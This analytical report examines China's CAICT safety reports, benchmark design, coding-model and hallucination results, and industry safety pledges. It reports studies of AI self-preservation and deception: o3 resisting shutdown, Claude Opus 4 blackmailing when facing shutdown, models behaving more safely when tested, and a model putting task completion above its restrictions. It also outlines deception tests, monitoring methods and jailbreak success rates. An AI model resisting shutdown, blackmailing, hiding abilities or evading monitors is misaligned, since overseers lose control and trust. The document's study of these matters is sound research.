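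CAICT's position on loss of control differed somewhat from that of TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models in the second version of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, released in September 2025. The two positions do not strictly conflict, since an institution can grow more concerned about a risk and still give other work priority.

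### "Alignment resistance" and self-awareness

CAICT's November 2025 report divides "frontier risks" in the model itself into "alignment resistance" and the development of self-awareness. Alignment is the effort to make a model's aims and behaviour match what people intend, so resistance suggests a model that works against that effort. For self-awareness, CAICT cited a case in which AI agents talked to each other in a non-human language. This is weak evidence, because programmers can give agents a compact code that is faster than speech, and software can use such a code without any sense of itself.

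Two months later, CAICT gave much better examples of resistance in its AI safety governance blue book, *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), though it did not use that label for them. It reported an experiment by Palisade Research, an American safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests. It also cited a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 84 per cent of runs when facing shutdown, and research that found some reasoning models behaved more safely under test than in real use. These situations were staged, so the rates do not predict how often models behave this way in ordinary service. They still complicate the ranking, because CAICT had put loss of control at medium-low on the grounds that it belongs to a future general AI. If weaker versions of the problem appear in models that companies already sell, their likelihood and maturity are no longer low,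 and they should have their own row.

All three findings came from researchers outside CAICT. CAICT's own testing for the blue book was on hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things.

### Chinese tests and foreign tests

CAICT's November 2025 report compared Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks. According to AI Safety in China, it found that their testing approaches overlap but their subjects differ. Foreign testers tend to concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese testers tend to concentrate on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values. CAICT drew a similar contrast in the blue book. It described the alliance's AI Safety Benchmark as a way to hold the legal bottom line on content, data and ethics, whereas METR, an American evaluation group, works with Anthropic and OpenAI to check whether models have reached dangerous levels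 of capability.

The comparison is more credible because CAICT had no obvious motive to play down its own coverage of frontier risks. It also fits the incentives, since Chinese developers must satisfy regulators about the content of a chatbot's answers before offering it to the public, which creates demand for tests of that content.

The difference shows in how researchers treat a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. CAICT and Ant Group searched the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 for sensitive material and called what they found a "new type of content security risk", according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. OpenAI's researchers read the same kind of text for signs that a model is cheating, a use that CAICT also recommended in the blue book.

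### The blue book of January 2026

The blue book's inner title page is dated 2025, so the book is easy to mistake for the November report. CAICT thanked Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, China Mobile and China Unicom, among others, for guidance and support. ChinAI, which covered a slide version, notes that its four authors came from CAICT, the alliance, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security, so two ministries with power over companies contributed to it.

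CAICT kept the split between endogenous and derivative risks and added new examples, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, flaws in AI agents, and tools that leave open-source models exposed to the internet. It also added difficulties companies face in managing safety, such as small safety teams that cannot influence a large corporation. The recommendations cover management and technology for model developers, deployers and users.

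The blue book gives developers much more specific guidance than the 2024 report. CAICT recommended three ways to train a model to behave safely after its main training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers. In direct preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers, one safe and one unsafe. In group relative policy optimisation, a separate reward model scores several answers to the same question, and training favours those that score better than the rest of the group. CAICT also separated two kinds of hallucination test, one that compares answers with known facts and one that checks whether an answer contradicts the user's input.

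The most notable addition is a set of tests for deception, which CAICT called "autonomy testing". It deals with models that comply on the surface and break the rules underneath, and CAICT gave developers three approaches:

- Mislead the model about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in real use, so that it cannot adjust its behaviour to the occasion. CAICT credited this to Anthropic, Redwood Research, New York University and the Canadian institute Mila.
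- Set "honeypots", which are dangerous tests disguised as routine tasks, to bring out abilities that the model hides, especially in chemistry and biology. The idea comes from Apollo Research, a British evaluation group.
- Monitor the chain of thought together with the final output, as OpenAI and the British group LASR Labs have proposed.

With this list, CAICT gave companies a research task on loss of control, which the 2021 framework did not contain. But every method on the list came from a Western laboratory or institute, and CAICT named no Chinese company that had tried one. In this area CAICT mainly passed foreign research on to Chinese industry. That can be useful, especially to a company without a safety team that follows the English literature, but the leading Chinese developers could have read the same papers themselves.

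CAICT also returned to weapons risks, writing that companies struggle to calculate the probability that someone will use AI for biochemical weapons. It cited OpenAI's internal rules, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, as an example of how to set limits. If the probability is that hard to estimate, the likelihood rating in the November method has little basis for this kind of risk.

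In the blue book, CAICT sorted future work by time instead of using the three-variable ranking, but the order is much the same. For the short and medium term, it named watermarks and other proof of where content comes from, explainable systems for medicine, finance and justice, better management inside companies, and safety tests for particular industries. It placed AI that exceeds human intelligence, or even becomes self-aware, in the distant future. It also called for research on "safety by design" in theory, algorithms and system architecture, but did not set a date for that research or assign it to anyone.

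CAICT also believed that governments elsewhere were moving the same way, turning from broad dangers to the risks that hold industry back. It cited the renaming of the Paris "safety" summit as an "action" summit and of Britain's AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute. In the same report, it noted that scientists had called in 2025 for red lines on AI behaviour and had issued a statement on the dangers of superintelligence. The near-term list was the more practical guide for a company deciding what to study next, and apart from explainability it consists largely of product engineering, management and testing.

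## How CAICT's safety tests are designed and run

CAICT ranks risks in words in its reports and scores some of them with its AI Safety Benchmark. The benchmark dates from April 2024, when CAICT had already been grading AI products for six years. In 2021 alone, its laboratory tested 107 products and services from more than 60 companies. Those earlier evaluations had little to do with safety. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, two of their three parts seem mainly to have measured how useful a product was, such as how well it translated. Chinese companies were therefore used to having CAICT grade their products before it began to grade safety.

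### From question bank to certificate

CAICT runs the benchmark jointly with the alliance's committee on safety governance. They have built a bank of 400,000 questions in Chinese, covering text, images and video. The alliance's members include companies whose models CAICT tests, so some companies may have influenced the questions their own models were tested on. That could improve the test, since developers know where their models fail, but it could also let them steer the test away from those weaknesses.

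In mid-2024 CAICT presented the safety benchmark as one component of Fangsheng, its general platform for evaluating AI, which also covers what models can do and how ready products are for use. CAICT's June 2024 report on the platform listed support for regulators among its four main purposes. The report called the hidden safety risks of AI a "sword of Damocles" and cited Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on the danger of AI taking over.

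Companies register for a batch of tests, and the alliance helps to recruit them. CAICT is well placed to recruit through the alliance because it is also the alliance's secretariat (*China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, a July 2025 report on the security news site Secrss). Registration is probably simple. For another of its 2026 assessments, of AI platforms for marketing and customer service, CAICT asked companies to scan a QR code and fill in an online form by 30 June.

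CAICT had opened registration for its first batch of 2026 safety tests by mid-March. It planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publish results. ChinAI's account of the announcement mentions no fee. CAICT sells testing as a service, so it may well charge, though it would have a reason to keep the price low if it wants many entrants.

Companies probably take the tests mainly for the certificate, which they can show to customers. In March 2024, a Chinese technology site announced under the headline "Highest Level!" that a product from Baidu's cloud business had passed CAICT's knowledge management assessment. That assessment did not test safety, but companies can use a safety certificate the same way to sell their products.

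CAICT can test some models without the company registering, because anyone can download a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Most of the models in the first round had published weights.

### The first round, April 2024

CAICT released its first results on 10 April 2024. It had put 7,343 questions, less than 2 per cent of the bank's eventual size, to eight language models. Seven were Chinese:

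- Qwen1.5, from Alibaba, with 72 billion parameters
- 360gpt-pro, from the security company 360, with 70 billion
- SenseChat-32K, from SenseTime, with 70 billion
- InternLM, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with 20 billion
- Baichuan, from the start-up of that name, with 13 billion
- AquilaChat2, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, with 7 billion
- ChatGLM3, from Zhipu, with 6 billion

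The eighth was Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from the American company Meta. The smaller models were not necessarily the ones behind their developers' public chatbots, so their scores were weak evidence about the products most people used.

The questions fell into twelve categories. Three covered ethnic, religious and gender bias, and three covered personal information, corporate secrets and intellectual property. Others covered pornography, violence, public order and morality, psychological pressure and dangerous chemicals. The last, "anti-human tendencies", was the only category about the model's own attitude to people.

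CAICT gave each model two scores. The Responsibility Score is the share of questions that the model answers accurately and appropriately. The Safety Score also counts refusals as successes. If a model answers *a* of *N* questions well and refuses *r* of them, then

Responsibility Score = *a* / *N*, and Safety Score = (*a* + *r*) / *N*.

The difference between the Responsibility Score and the Safety Score is the model's refusal rate. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions well, refuses 100 and gives 200 bad answers, it scores 70 per cent for responsibility and 80 per cent for safety. A second model that answers 300 well, refuses 650 and gives 50 bad answers scores 30 and 95 per cent. The second is safer by CAICT's measure but would frustrate users. Publishing both scores was sensible because a developer could easily raise the Safety Score with a filter that blocks whole subjects, whereas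 raising the Responsibility Score requires teaching the model to handle difficult questions properly.

The US-based consortium MLCommons marks answers differently in *AILuminate*, its safety benchmark for chatbots. It uses separate "safety evaluator" models to find answers that violate its guidelines. It then grades each system on a five-point scale from poor to excellent, according to its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*.

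#### Power, rights and hostility to humanity

In the original benchmark, CAICT placed the heading "AI consciousness" under ethics, next to bias and mental health. The heading contained two items, hostility to humanity and the "appeals for rights" mentioned earlier. Only hostility to humanity appears among the twelve categories of the April round.

Translators disagree about the second item. The Chinese words for "rights" (权利) and "power" (权力) are both pronounced *quánlì* and differ by one character. *Abandoned?*, ChinAI's mid-2025 review of three Chinese safety tests, translated the item as "Appeal for power". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* considered that reading possible because CAICT's chart contained two obvious typos of a similar kind, but preferred "rights" because Chinese legal scholars had used the same phrase for AI systems that ask humans to grant them rights.

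The difference matters because a model that seeks power is a standard worry in research on loss of control, while a model that asks for rights might only be repeating science fiction. On either reading, CAICT seems to have tested what a model wrote when questioned. A model that expresses contempt for people may have no means or tendency to harm them, and a deceptive model could give polite answers. CAICT may simply have been concerned about how such statements affect users.

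The test items still went beyond what most Chinese regulators were asking about at the time. Researchers at Tianjin University, which was one of CAICT's partners in Fangsheng, had similar interests. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) describes the university's OpenEval benchmark, which includes tests for "self-awareness" and "power-seeking".

### Quarterly rounds and narrower results

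CAICT then ran the tests quarterly. It released the second-quarter results on 30 July 2024 and was recruiting for the third quarter by mid-August. By then it had reorganised the questions under social ethics, data security, and "bottom lines and red lines". The last category covered illegal and politically sensitive content. Politics had not been among the twelve categories in April.

The August update also added attack methods to the test. In a jailbreak, a user words a request to get around the model's safety training, for instance by presenting it as a scene in a play. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. These attacks made the test harder, because a model that refuses a direct request may comply when the request is disguised. In the last quarter of 2024, CAICT tried such attacks on seven language models and nine multimodal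 models, which handle images as well as text.

The published results then narrowed, and CAICT's release for the first quarter of 2025, on 8 May, dealt only with hallucination. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, concluded in *Abandoned?* that the benchmark was shrinking. In March 2026 he corrected himself, saying he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models, published in July 2025. These covered 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen family and Zhipu's GLM family, which CAICT sorted into four grades from "controllable" to high risk.

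Even after the coding tests came out, the newsletter AI Safety in China concluded that CAICT's published results had narrowed during 2025 to hallucination and coding. CAICT may have kept testing for bias or hostility to humanity without publishing the results. But other companies can learn only from what CAICT publishes, and in 2025 it published no new figures on several problems it had tested a year before.

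There were good reasons to test for hallucination and malicious code. A chatbot that hallucinates is of little use to a bank or hospital, and companies were rapidly adopting coding models. Both problems are also easier to score than hostility to humanity, because a tester can check a statement against the facts or see whether the model wrote the malicious program.

### Version 2.0 and the tests open in 2026

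On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0, which AI Safety in China calls the most comprehensive overhaul yet. It kept the three original dimensions of content safety, adversarial safety and application safety, and added frontier safety, sector-specific safety, and the safety of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision. CAICT had been evaluating agents since April 2024, but at first it mainly tested abilities such as planning and tool use.

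The registration list for the first half of 2026 has five categories: AI's internal safety, platforms, applications, "AI-empowered" safety capabilities, and infrastructure. The table compares version 2.0 with the example tests that ChinAI picked from that list. The matches are based on the tests' names, so they are approximate.

| Dimension in version 2.0 | What it covers | Examples from the 2026 registration list |
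|---|---|---|
| Content safety | Harmful or forbidden output | None |
| Adversarial safety | Resistance to attacks | Safety of coding models, probably in part |
| Application safety | Products that use AI | Safety of AI smartphones |
| Frontier safety | Self-awareness, deception, loss of control, misuse in dangerous fields | None |
| Sector safety | Energy, finance, transport and others | None |
| Agents | Agents and the platforms that run them | Automated agent safety tests |
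| No obvious match | | Trustworthiness of platforms for developing models; "AI coding autonomy rate" |

ChinAI gave only a selection, so CAICT may have covered subjects missing from it. But AI Safety in China found that the tests announced for the first half of the year covered only part of version 2.0, and said it was unclear when CAICT would systematically test the new frontier and sector risks.

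Two of the entries may have less to do with the safety of models than their English names suggest. CAICT put the agent tests under "AI-empowered" safety, a heading that would better suit tests of agents that do security work than tests of whether an agent is itself dangerous. The "autonomy rate" could measure how much of a program AI writes without help, or how much of the code a company developed itself. The second reading is plausible because the usual Chinese word for autonomy, *zizhu*, also means self-reliance in industrial policy, and the test belongs to the infrastructure category. It would also fit CAICT's old worry about dependence on foreign technology.

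A company that registered in spring 2026 thus had reason to work on its coding model, phone assistant or development platform. None of the known examples required it to study deception, although CAICT had described three ways to test for it in the January blue book and added it to the benchmark in February. This may be because such tests are hard to run and the methods are new. Demand may matter too, since a phone maker can advertise a certificate for safe AI phones, while few customers in 2026 were asking for proof that a chatbot does not scheme.

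Agents were different because officials were already worried about them. The open-source agent OpenClaw spread quickly in China in early 2026, and on 5 February MIIT's vulnerability database warned of security risks in some versions. The alliance responded by running security tests and collecting good practice from cloud providers that hosted the agent. CAICT's first results of 2026 were also about agents, specifically those that run on users' own devices. Version 2.0 came out only five days after the ministry's first warning, so CAICT must have planned its section on agents earlier. Even so, the first tests to go ahead were on agents, which were worrying its ministry.

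### Other Chinese safety tests

CAICT has maintained its safety benchmark better than its early rivals have maintained theirs. SuperCLUE, a Chinese group that ranks models, launched SuperCLUE-Safety in September 2023. When Ding checked in mid-2025, the group was still updating its other benchmarks about once a week, but it had last added models to the safety test in January 2024. It had meanwhile produced a separate security benchmark with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Flames, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan University released in November 2023, covers general principles of harmlessness as well as Chinese values such as harmony. Its developers last updated its public code page that December. Companies can still run these older tests themselves, but the published rankings omit every model released since those last updates.

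Safety tests also need regular updates because developers can train on questions that stay the same for a long time, deliberately or by accident, which raises scores without making the models safer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) designed *LiveSecBench*, a Chinese-language safety test, to address this problem. They update it continuously, using software to generate new questions and people to check them.

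CAICT's tests cover fewer risks than *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao et al., 2026), a benchmark from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and its partners. It sorts risks into 20 areas and 94 finer dimensions, including loss of control, self-replication, biological and chemical hazards, and eight industrial sectors. The team tested 22 models, among them Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Doubao and Qwen, applied five kinds of jailbreak, and published comparisons that name the models. Much of what CAICT listed in version 2.0 was therefore testable in 2026, at least in a rough, early form. It is too early to know whether the Beijing institute will continue the project.

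CAICT also has a competitor inside its own ministry. In 2026 another MIIT body, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark. It argued that existing frameworks did not meet governance needs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. The new test is meant to cover 31 risks in five categories. TC260's basic requirements for generative AI services also list 31 risks, so the centre may be designing the test to help companies comply with official standards. If it succeeds, companies will have less reason to choose CAICT.

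### Why the tests could steer research, and what weakens them

If tests spur research as Sheehan hoped, they do so because regular scores give engineers a target and show managers whether their spending works. Tong and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Nearly all the models they tested did well on long-established risks such as hate speech and privacy, but much worse on risky autonomy, deception in social settings and catastrophic risks. They suggest that developers have built the older risks into their training data and filters because testers defined them first and examined them most closely.

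This is a conjecture, and the same results are partly evidence against it. The models also did well in the eight industrial sectors, where testing is recent, perhaps because the questions resemble familiar ones about privacy and misuse. Blocking an insult is also easier than making an agent obey an order to stop, regardless of what people test. High scores may also overstate how safe a model is. In the team's jailbreak experiments, Llama models seemed robust to direct requests, but attacks succeeded several times as often, and in some cases far more often than that, when the researchers disguised the requests.

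In tests for forbidden content, CAICT's own contribution is hard to separate from that of the regulators. TC260's requirements use a "sampling qualified rate", the share of samples containing none of the 31 listed risks, according to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. Such measures matter even to chatbot developers that never enter CAICT's benchmark. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence* introduces the later national standard and doubts that regulators can enforce its stricter parts, given the fierce competition in the industry. Even so, companies probably give more weight to an official requirement with patchy enforcement than to an optional test of the same thing. CAICT has more room to influence research on hallucination, coding and agents, where its tests go beyond a check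 for forbidden content.

Voluntary entry limits the influence of CAICT's tests, because a company that expects a bad grade can stay away. The companies that most need to improve are therefore the least likely to register. CAICT can test models with public weights without the developer's participation, and could have done so for all three model families in its coding tests. It has less freedom with closed models, because independent testers depend on the access the developer gives them.

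CAICT also publishes most results without saying which model earned which score. In April 2024 it listed the eight models and gave the scores separately, so customers could not use them to choose between Qwen and Baichuan, and outsiders could not tell whether the Chinese models did better than Llama. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reports that Britain's AI Safety Institute did much the same a month later, calling its five models red, purple, green, blue and yellow. Anonymity helps to attract entrants, and CAICT could lose many of them if it named the worst performers.

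A company that learns its own score can still work out its rank among rivals it knows by name, which may be enough to embarrass its engineers. But customers, journalists and investors cannot add to the pressure. Companies rarely publish safety results themselves. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers and found a published safety result for only 31 of them, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Certificates make the public record more one-sided, because companies can advertise passes without disclosing failures.

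Chinese safety testers can name a Chinese model in public. In November 2026, the Global Times article *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reported that Fangcun AI, a private safety company, had published an assessment of DeepSeek's version 4.1. Fangcun found large improvements over earlier versions, but also cases in which the model prioritized finishing a task over following restrictions. Its chief executive added that the problems were not specific to DeepSeek. CAICT would have to be more careful than Fangcun, because it needs the companies it tests to register for the next batch.

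## What CAICT's published test results show

CAICT has published safety test results since April 2024, but it has tested different topics in different rounds and has rarely said which model received which score. The table lists the main rounds.

| Round | Subject | Models | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Twelve categories of harmful or biased answers | 8 language models | Two scores per model, listed apart from the names |
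| Late 2024 | Resistance to jailbreaks and other attacks | 7 language models, 9 multimodal models | Scores without company names |
| Early 2025 | Hallucination | 15 models | All above 10 per cent |
| July 2025, in full in November | Malicious and faulty code | 15 open-source coding models | 11 at medium or high risk |
| Early 2026 | Harmful text and harmful tasks | Agents on users' own devices | Little harmful text, but unreliable refusal of harmful tasks |

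### The 2025 tests of coding models

CAICT has published more detail about coding models than about any other subject. It tested 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu's GLM family and two from DeepSeek. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT rated one model as "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high, and rated coding models as a group as medium risk.

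The tests covered three tasks. In text-to-code, the model writes a program from a user's description in words. In code-to-code, it rewrites a program the user supplies. In code-to-text, it explains what a program does. Across these tasks, CAICT looked for malfunctions, such as invented or faulty code, and for misuse, such as writing malicious software.

In the January 2026 blue book, CAICT described a set of more than 15,000 test items for coding models, probably the one it used here. CAICT built risky requests from fragments of real open-source projects and applied known attack methods to them. The set covers nine programming languages, 14 kinds of function and 13 attack methods. If CAICT spread the items evenly, each combination of language, function and attack method would have about nine. The full set is large enough to estimate an overall rate, but nine items are too few to tell whether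 a model is weak on a particular combination.

CAICT's main findings on misuse were these:

- In text-to-code, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts.
- 9.5 per cent of outputs could cause real harm without any modification.
- Models refused fewer than 40 per cent of requests that used advanced prompt attacks.
- In code-to-code, models resisted malicious rewriting 53.7 per cent of the time, so they failed to resist it in the other 46.3 per cent.

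CAICT also found errors when models explained code, but it considered that task less open to misuse.

The 9.5 per cent figure has two possible readings. If CAICT counted all outputs, about one attempt in ten produced ready-to-use attack code, which made up 29 per cent of the outputs that worked. If CAICT counted only the outputs that worked, about 3 per cent of attempts produced ready-to-use code (0.327 × 0.095 = 0.031). The word "outputs" slightly favours the first reading.

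"Non-experts" is also ambiguous. CAICT may have recruited people who cannot program, or it may have written the plain requests they would make. The way it built its test items suggests that it wrote the requests itself. In that case, the 32.7 per cent measures how models respond to simple wording, not whether a beginner could choose a target, install the program there and escape detection.

The 32.7 per cent figure also depends on a model's caution and its programming ability, because an attempt can fail when the model refuses or when it writes code that does not run. If a developer improves a model's programming without changing its safety training, more attempts will succeed and the model will look less safe. The refusal rate does not have this problem, so it is the better measure of a developer's safety work.

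An academic test gives the refusal rate some outside support. *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025) combined 320 manually written requests for malicious code with 11 jailbreak methods to make 3,520 prompts. Mainstream models refused 60.93 per cent of the original requests on average, but only 39.92 per cent once the attacks were added. This is close to CAICT's "below 40 per cent", though the match is partly luck, because the two tests used different prompts and CAICT does not say how far below 40 the rate was. Both tests found that models fail to refuse most disguised requests, and this is the best supported of CAICT's findings.

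CAICT's commentary went further, warning that coding models could enable autonomous cyberattacks on a wide scale. Its tests provide little evidence for this because they measured what models write on request. PACEbench, a test from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, examines the question more directly by having seven leading models attack simulated networks. The models exploited some single flaws but did much worse when they had to work through several machines, and none got past real defences such as a web application firewall. PACEbench concluded in 2025 that models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks.

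That reassurance is now out of date. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that a newer model from Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had cyber abilities similar to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, after the PACEbench tests. CAICT's 2025 ratings are also out of date, because they describe what three companies offered in the middle of that year.

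### Attacks, hallucination and DeepSeek's reasoning

ChinAI reports that CAICT's attack tests in late 2024 covered multimodal models including DeepSeek-VL-Chat, but customers could not find out how well that model withstood the attacks.

A year later, CAICT reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, which it did not name, showed a "200% surge" in its rate of harmful output under attack, according to ChinAI. This means the rate tripled. It could have risen from 1 to 3 per cent, which might need a minor fix, or from 20 to 60 per cent, in which case the model should probably not be on sale. DeepSeek's R1 is an obvious guess, but several Chinese companies released reasoning models in 2025.

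A chart in a later CAICT report covers 15 models and probably shows the results of the early 2025 hallucination round. ChinAI notes that all 15 hallucinated at rates above 10 per cent, and that the rates varied widely. In the blue book, CAICT put the rate above 10 per cent for language models and above 30 per cent for multimodal ones.

These figures are minimums. A hospital can learn from them that every model has the problem, but it cannot use them to choose a model, because 11 per cent and 40 per cent are both "above 10 per cent". A rate of 10 per cent also does not mean that one in ten everyday answers is false. A test full of obscure facts will catch more errors than ordinary conversation, and a test that compares answers with a document will catch different kinds of errors.

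CAICT concluded more broadly that models hallucinate more as they get better at creative tasks such as mathematical reasoning and writing code. This may be true of some models, but to support the claim CAICT would have to compare each model's hallucination rate with its ability, and a shared minimum doesn't allow that comparison. The claim matters to developers because a research director who believes it may accept a higher error rate in a more capable model instead of looking for a method that improves both accuracy and ability.

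CAICT usually doesn't name the models it tests, but its joint test with Ant Group is an exception. They examined the full 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1 and found that 6 per cent of its reasoning processes involved sensitive categories. That rate would be low if the testers mostly asked about forbidden subjects, but high if they asked about everyday ones such as homework and recipes. A model may also mention a forbidden subject while reasoning that it should refuse, which is what the developer wants.

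The easy fix for developers is to train the model to stop writing such passages, but this could harm other safety work. CAICT itself recommends reading a model's reasoning for signs of deception, and reasoning that a developer has altered to satisfy censors may be less useful for that purpose.

CAICT's first results of 2026 concerned agents that run on users' own devices. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, which gives no figures, the agents rarely generated harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The contrast makes sense, because an instruction to delete a folder or forward a contact list may contain no forbidden words, so a filter that works well for a chatbot would let it through. Developers would have to find a way for the agent to judge the likely effect of an action. Of all CAICT's results, this one points most clearly to research that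 companies still have to do.

### A worked example: did Alibaba's models improve?

A bank that uses one of Alibaba's Qwen models might want to know whether Alibaba has made its coding models safer. In 2025 the bank could see that CAICT had tested nine Qwen models and that 11 of the 15 models in the round were at medium or high risk. Only four models were at lower risk, so at least five of the Qwen models, and possibly all nine, were at medium or high risk.

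The totals don't support similar conclusions about DeepSeek and Zhipu. DeepSeek's two models could both be among the four safest, or they could be the two that CAICT rated high risk. All four of Zhipu's models may have been rated low risk or better, or none may have been.

Suppose CAICT repeats the test with the same number of models from each company and finds eight at medium or high risk, down from 11. The second column of figures below is invented.

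| Models at medium or high risk | 2025 round | Imaginary later round |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 11 | 8 |
| Alibaba's nine | 5 to 9 | 2 to 8 |
| DeepSeek's two | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Zhipu's four | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 |

The bank can conclude that coding models as a group did better on CAICT's test, but it can't tell whether its own supplier, Alibaba, improved. Alibaba's number could have fallen from nine to two, a large improvement, or risen from five to eight while its competitors improved.

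Naming the models would solve only part of the problem. CAICT would also have to ask the same questions, or equally difficult ones, in both rounds and draw the line between low and medium risk in the same place. The bank would need the refusal rate as well as the rate of working attack code, since the code rate can rise just because a model gets better at programming.

CAICT's actual rounds fall far short of this. The subject changed from round to round, so even the anonymous totals cannot be compared. The assessments CAICT planned for June and July 2026 include coding models again, which would allow a first comparison of two rounds on the same subject if CAICT keeps its questions and grades comparable.

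### What others can check

The coding round is the most independent of CAICT's tests. All 15 models were open source, so their developers could neither refuse testing nor submit a specially prepared version. CAICT rated 11 of the 15 as medium or high risk, even though its ties to the industry would normally lead a tester to be lenient.

The R1 test was less independent. Ant, one of the testers, is linked to Alibaba, which competes with DeepSeek, so Ant may have had an interest in an unflattering result. That does not make the 6 per cent figure wrong. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so a third party could repeat the test if it had the questions and knew how the testers had defined a sensitive category.

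CAICT's November report also describes a finding by Peking University researchers that a short question about paths in a tree, a type of mathematical diagram, could make R1 reason endlessly. Random garbled characters had the same effect. Because the question is published, anyone with a copy of the model can repeat the test. CAICT's rates are harder to check because they depend on thousands of prompts and on the testers' rules for scoring the answers.

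CAICT has reason to be careful with its prompts, because publishing thousands of attack requests would help people who want malicious code, and developers could train their models on them. As a compromise, it could release a small sample with the full scoring rules and keep the rest for future rounds. Outsiders could then judge whether the questions were fair and estimate how much the results depend on them.

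CAICT acknowledged in the blue book that risks such as hallucination and bias are hard to standardise and quantify, that many uses of AI depend heavily on their setting and are hard to reproduce, and that testers have not agreed on methods, datasets or measures. As a result, it said, the findings of different bodies are hard to compare. This applies to CAICT's own numbers too, so they are more useful as evidence that a weakness exists, especially where another group has also found it, than as measurements of its size.

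The American assessment of GLM-5.2 shows the advantage of naming a model. CAISI gave the model's name and release date, compared it with identified rivals and called its performance on safeguards and security "mixed". If CAISI tests Zhipu's next model, readers can see whether the company has improved. CAISI belongs to a government that regards Chinese AI companies as competitors, so readers may reasonably want a second opinion. CAICT could supply one by naming the models it grades, and agreement between the two state testers would be more convincing than either result alone.

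### Whether developers changed their models

The most direct sign of influence would be a developer publicly reporting that it repaired a model after a bad result. In the blue book, CAICT wrote that testing by industry bodies raises the safety of large models, but it gave no scores from before and after a repair and named no model that a developer had fixed because of the benchmark. It described safety measures at many companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and the speech-technology company iFlytek, without tracing any of them to a test result. CAICT had every reason to advertise such a case, so its silence is some evidence that the benchmark did not prompt repairs. This evidence is not conclusive, because companies may have repaired models privately and preferred not to mention a poor grade.

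Z.ai, one of the three developers in the coding round, publicly changed its plans for safety reasons in 2026. On 14 August, it announced that its new model, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, as reported in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The timing of this work matters for an open model because, once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't recall them or make sure that anyone installs a safer version.

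Z.ai's delay concerned the danger that CAICT had measured a year earlier, and the company may have had CAICT's tests in mind. But the reason it gave was the new model's ability, which it had discovered itself. Other explanations fit the dates better. CAISI had published its assessment of the previous model only five weeks before, and Z.ai would have known that American officials and journalists were likely to examine the next one. Z.ai had also signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. CAICT's influence would be clearer if Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's refusal rate on CAICT's questions, or had described its controls using CAICT's categories of text-to-code, code-to-code and code-to-text.

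CAICT has helped fix at least one software flaw outside the benchmark. After OpenClaw spread through China, researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University disclosed a vulnerability in it and supplied a patch. Outsiders can trace CAICT's contribution because the researchers named the product and published the flaw with the patch.

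## The December 2024 safety commitments and their revisions

Companies can take CAICT's tests without promising to act on the results, but the AIIA separately asked companies to make safety commitments. On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the AIIA's AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary six-part pledge, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). The policy database AGORA dates the text 1 December, probably as a placeholder for the month. Concordia AI called the pledge the strongest collective position on AI safety that Chinese industry had yet taken.

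Companies that sign the pledge commit to doing safety research, which reading a CAICT report or entering a benchmark does not require of them. But only one of the pledge's six parts is about research, and its wording leaves companies a lot of discretion.

### The 17 companies

The China AI Industry Alliance (2024) published the list of signatories with the text. They fall into five rough groups:

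- Large technology companies: Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Volcano Engine, the cloud business of ByteDance
- Start-ups that build language models: DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI
- Older AI companies: SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm
- A security company: 360
- State telecoms operators: China Mobile and the AI subsidiary of China Telecom

AGORA's English copy translates DeepSeek's Chinese name literally as "DeepQuest", so a search for "DeepSeek" finds nothing. The copy lists MiniMax under its registered name, Xiyu.

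ByteDance signed through its cloud business, and the parent company is not on the list. China Telecom also signed through a subsidiary, while China Mobile signed as a group. It is unclear from the text whether a commitment by one company in a group binds the others, so some signatures may cover less than they seem to.

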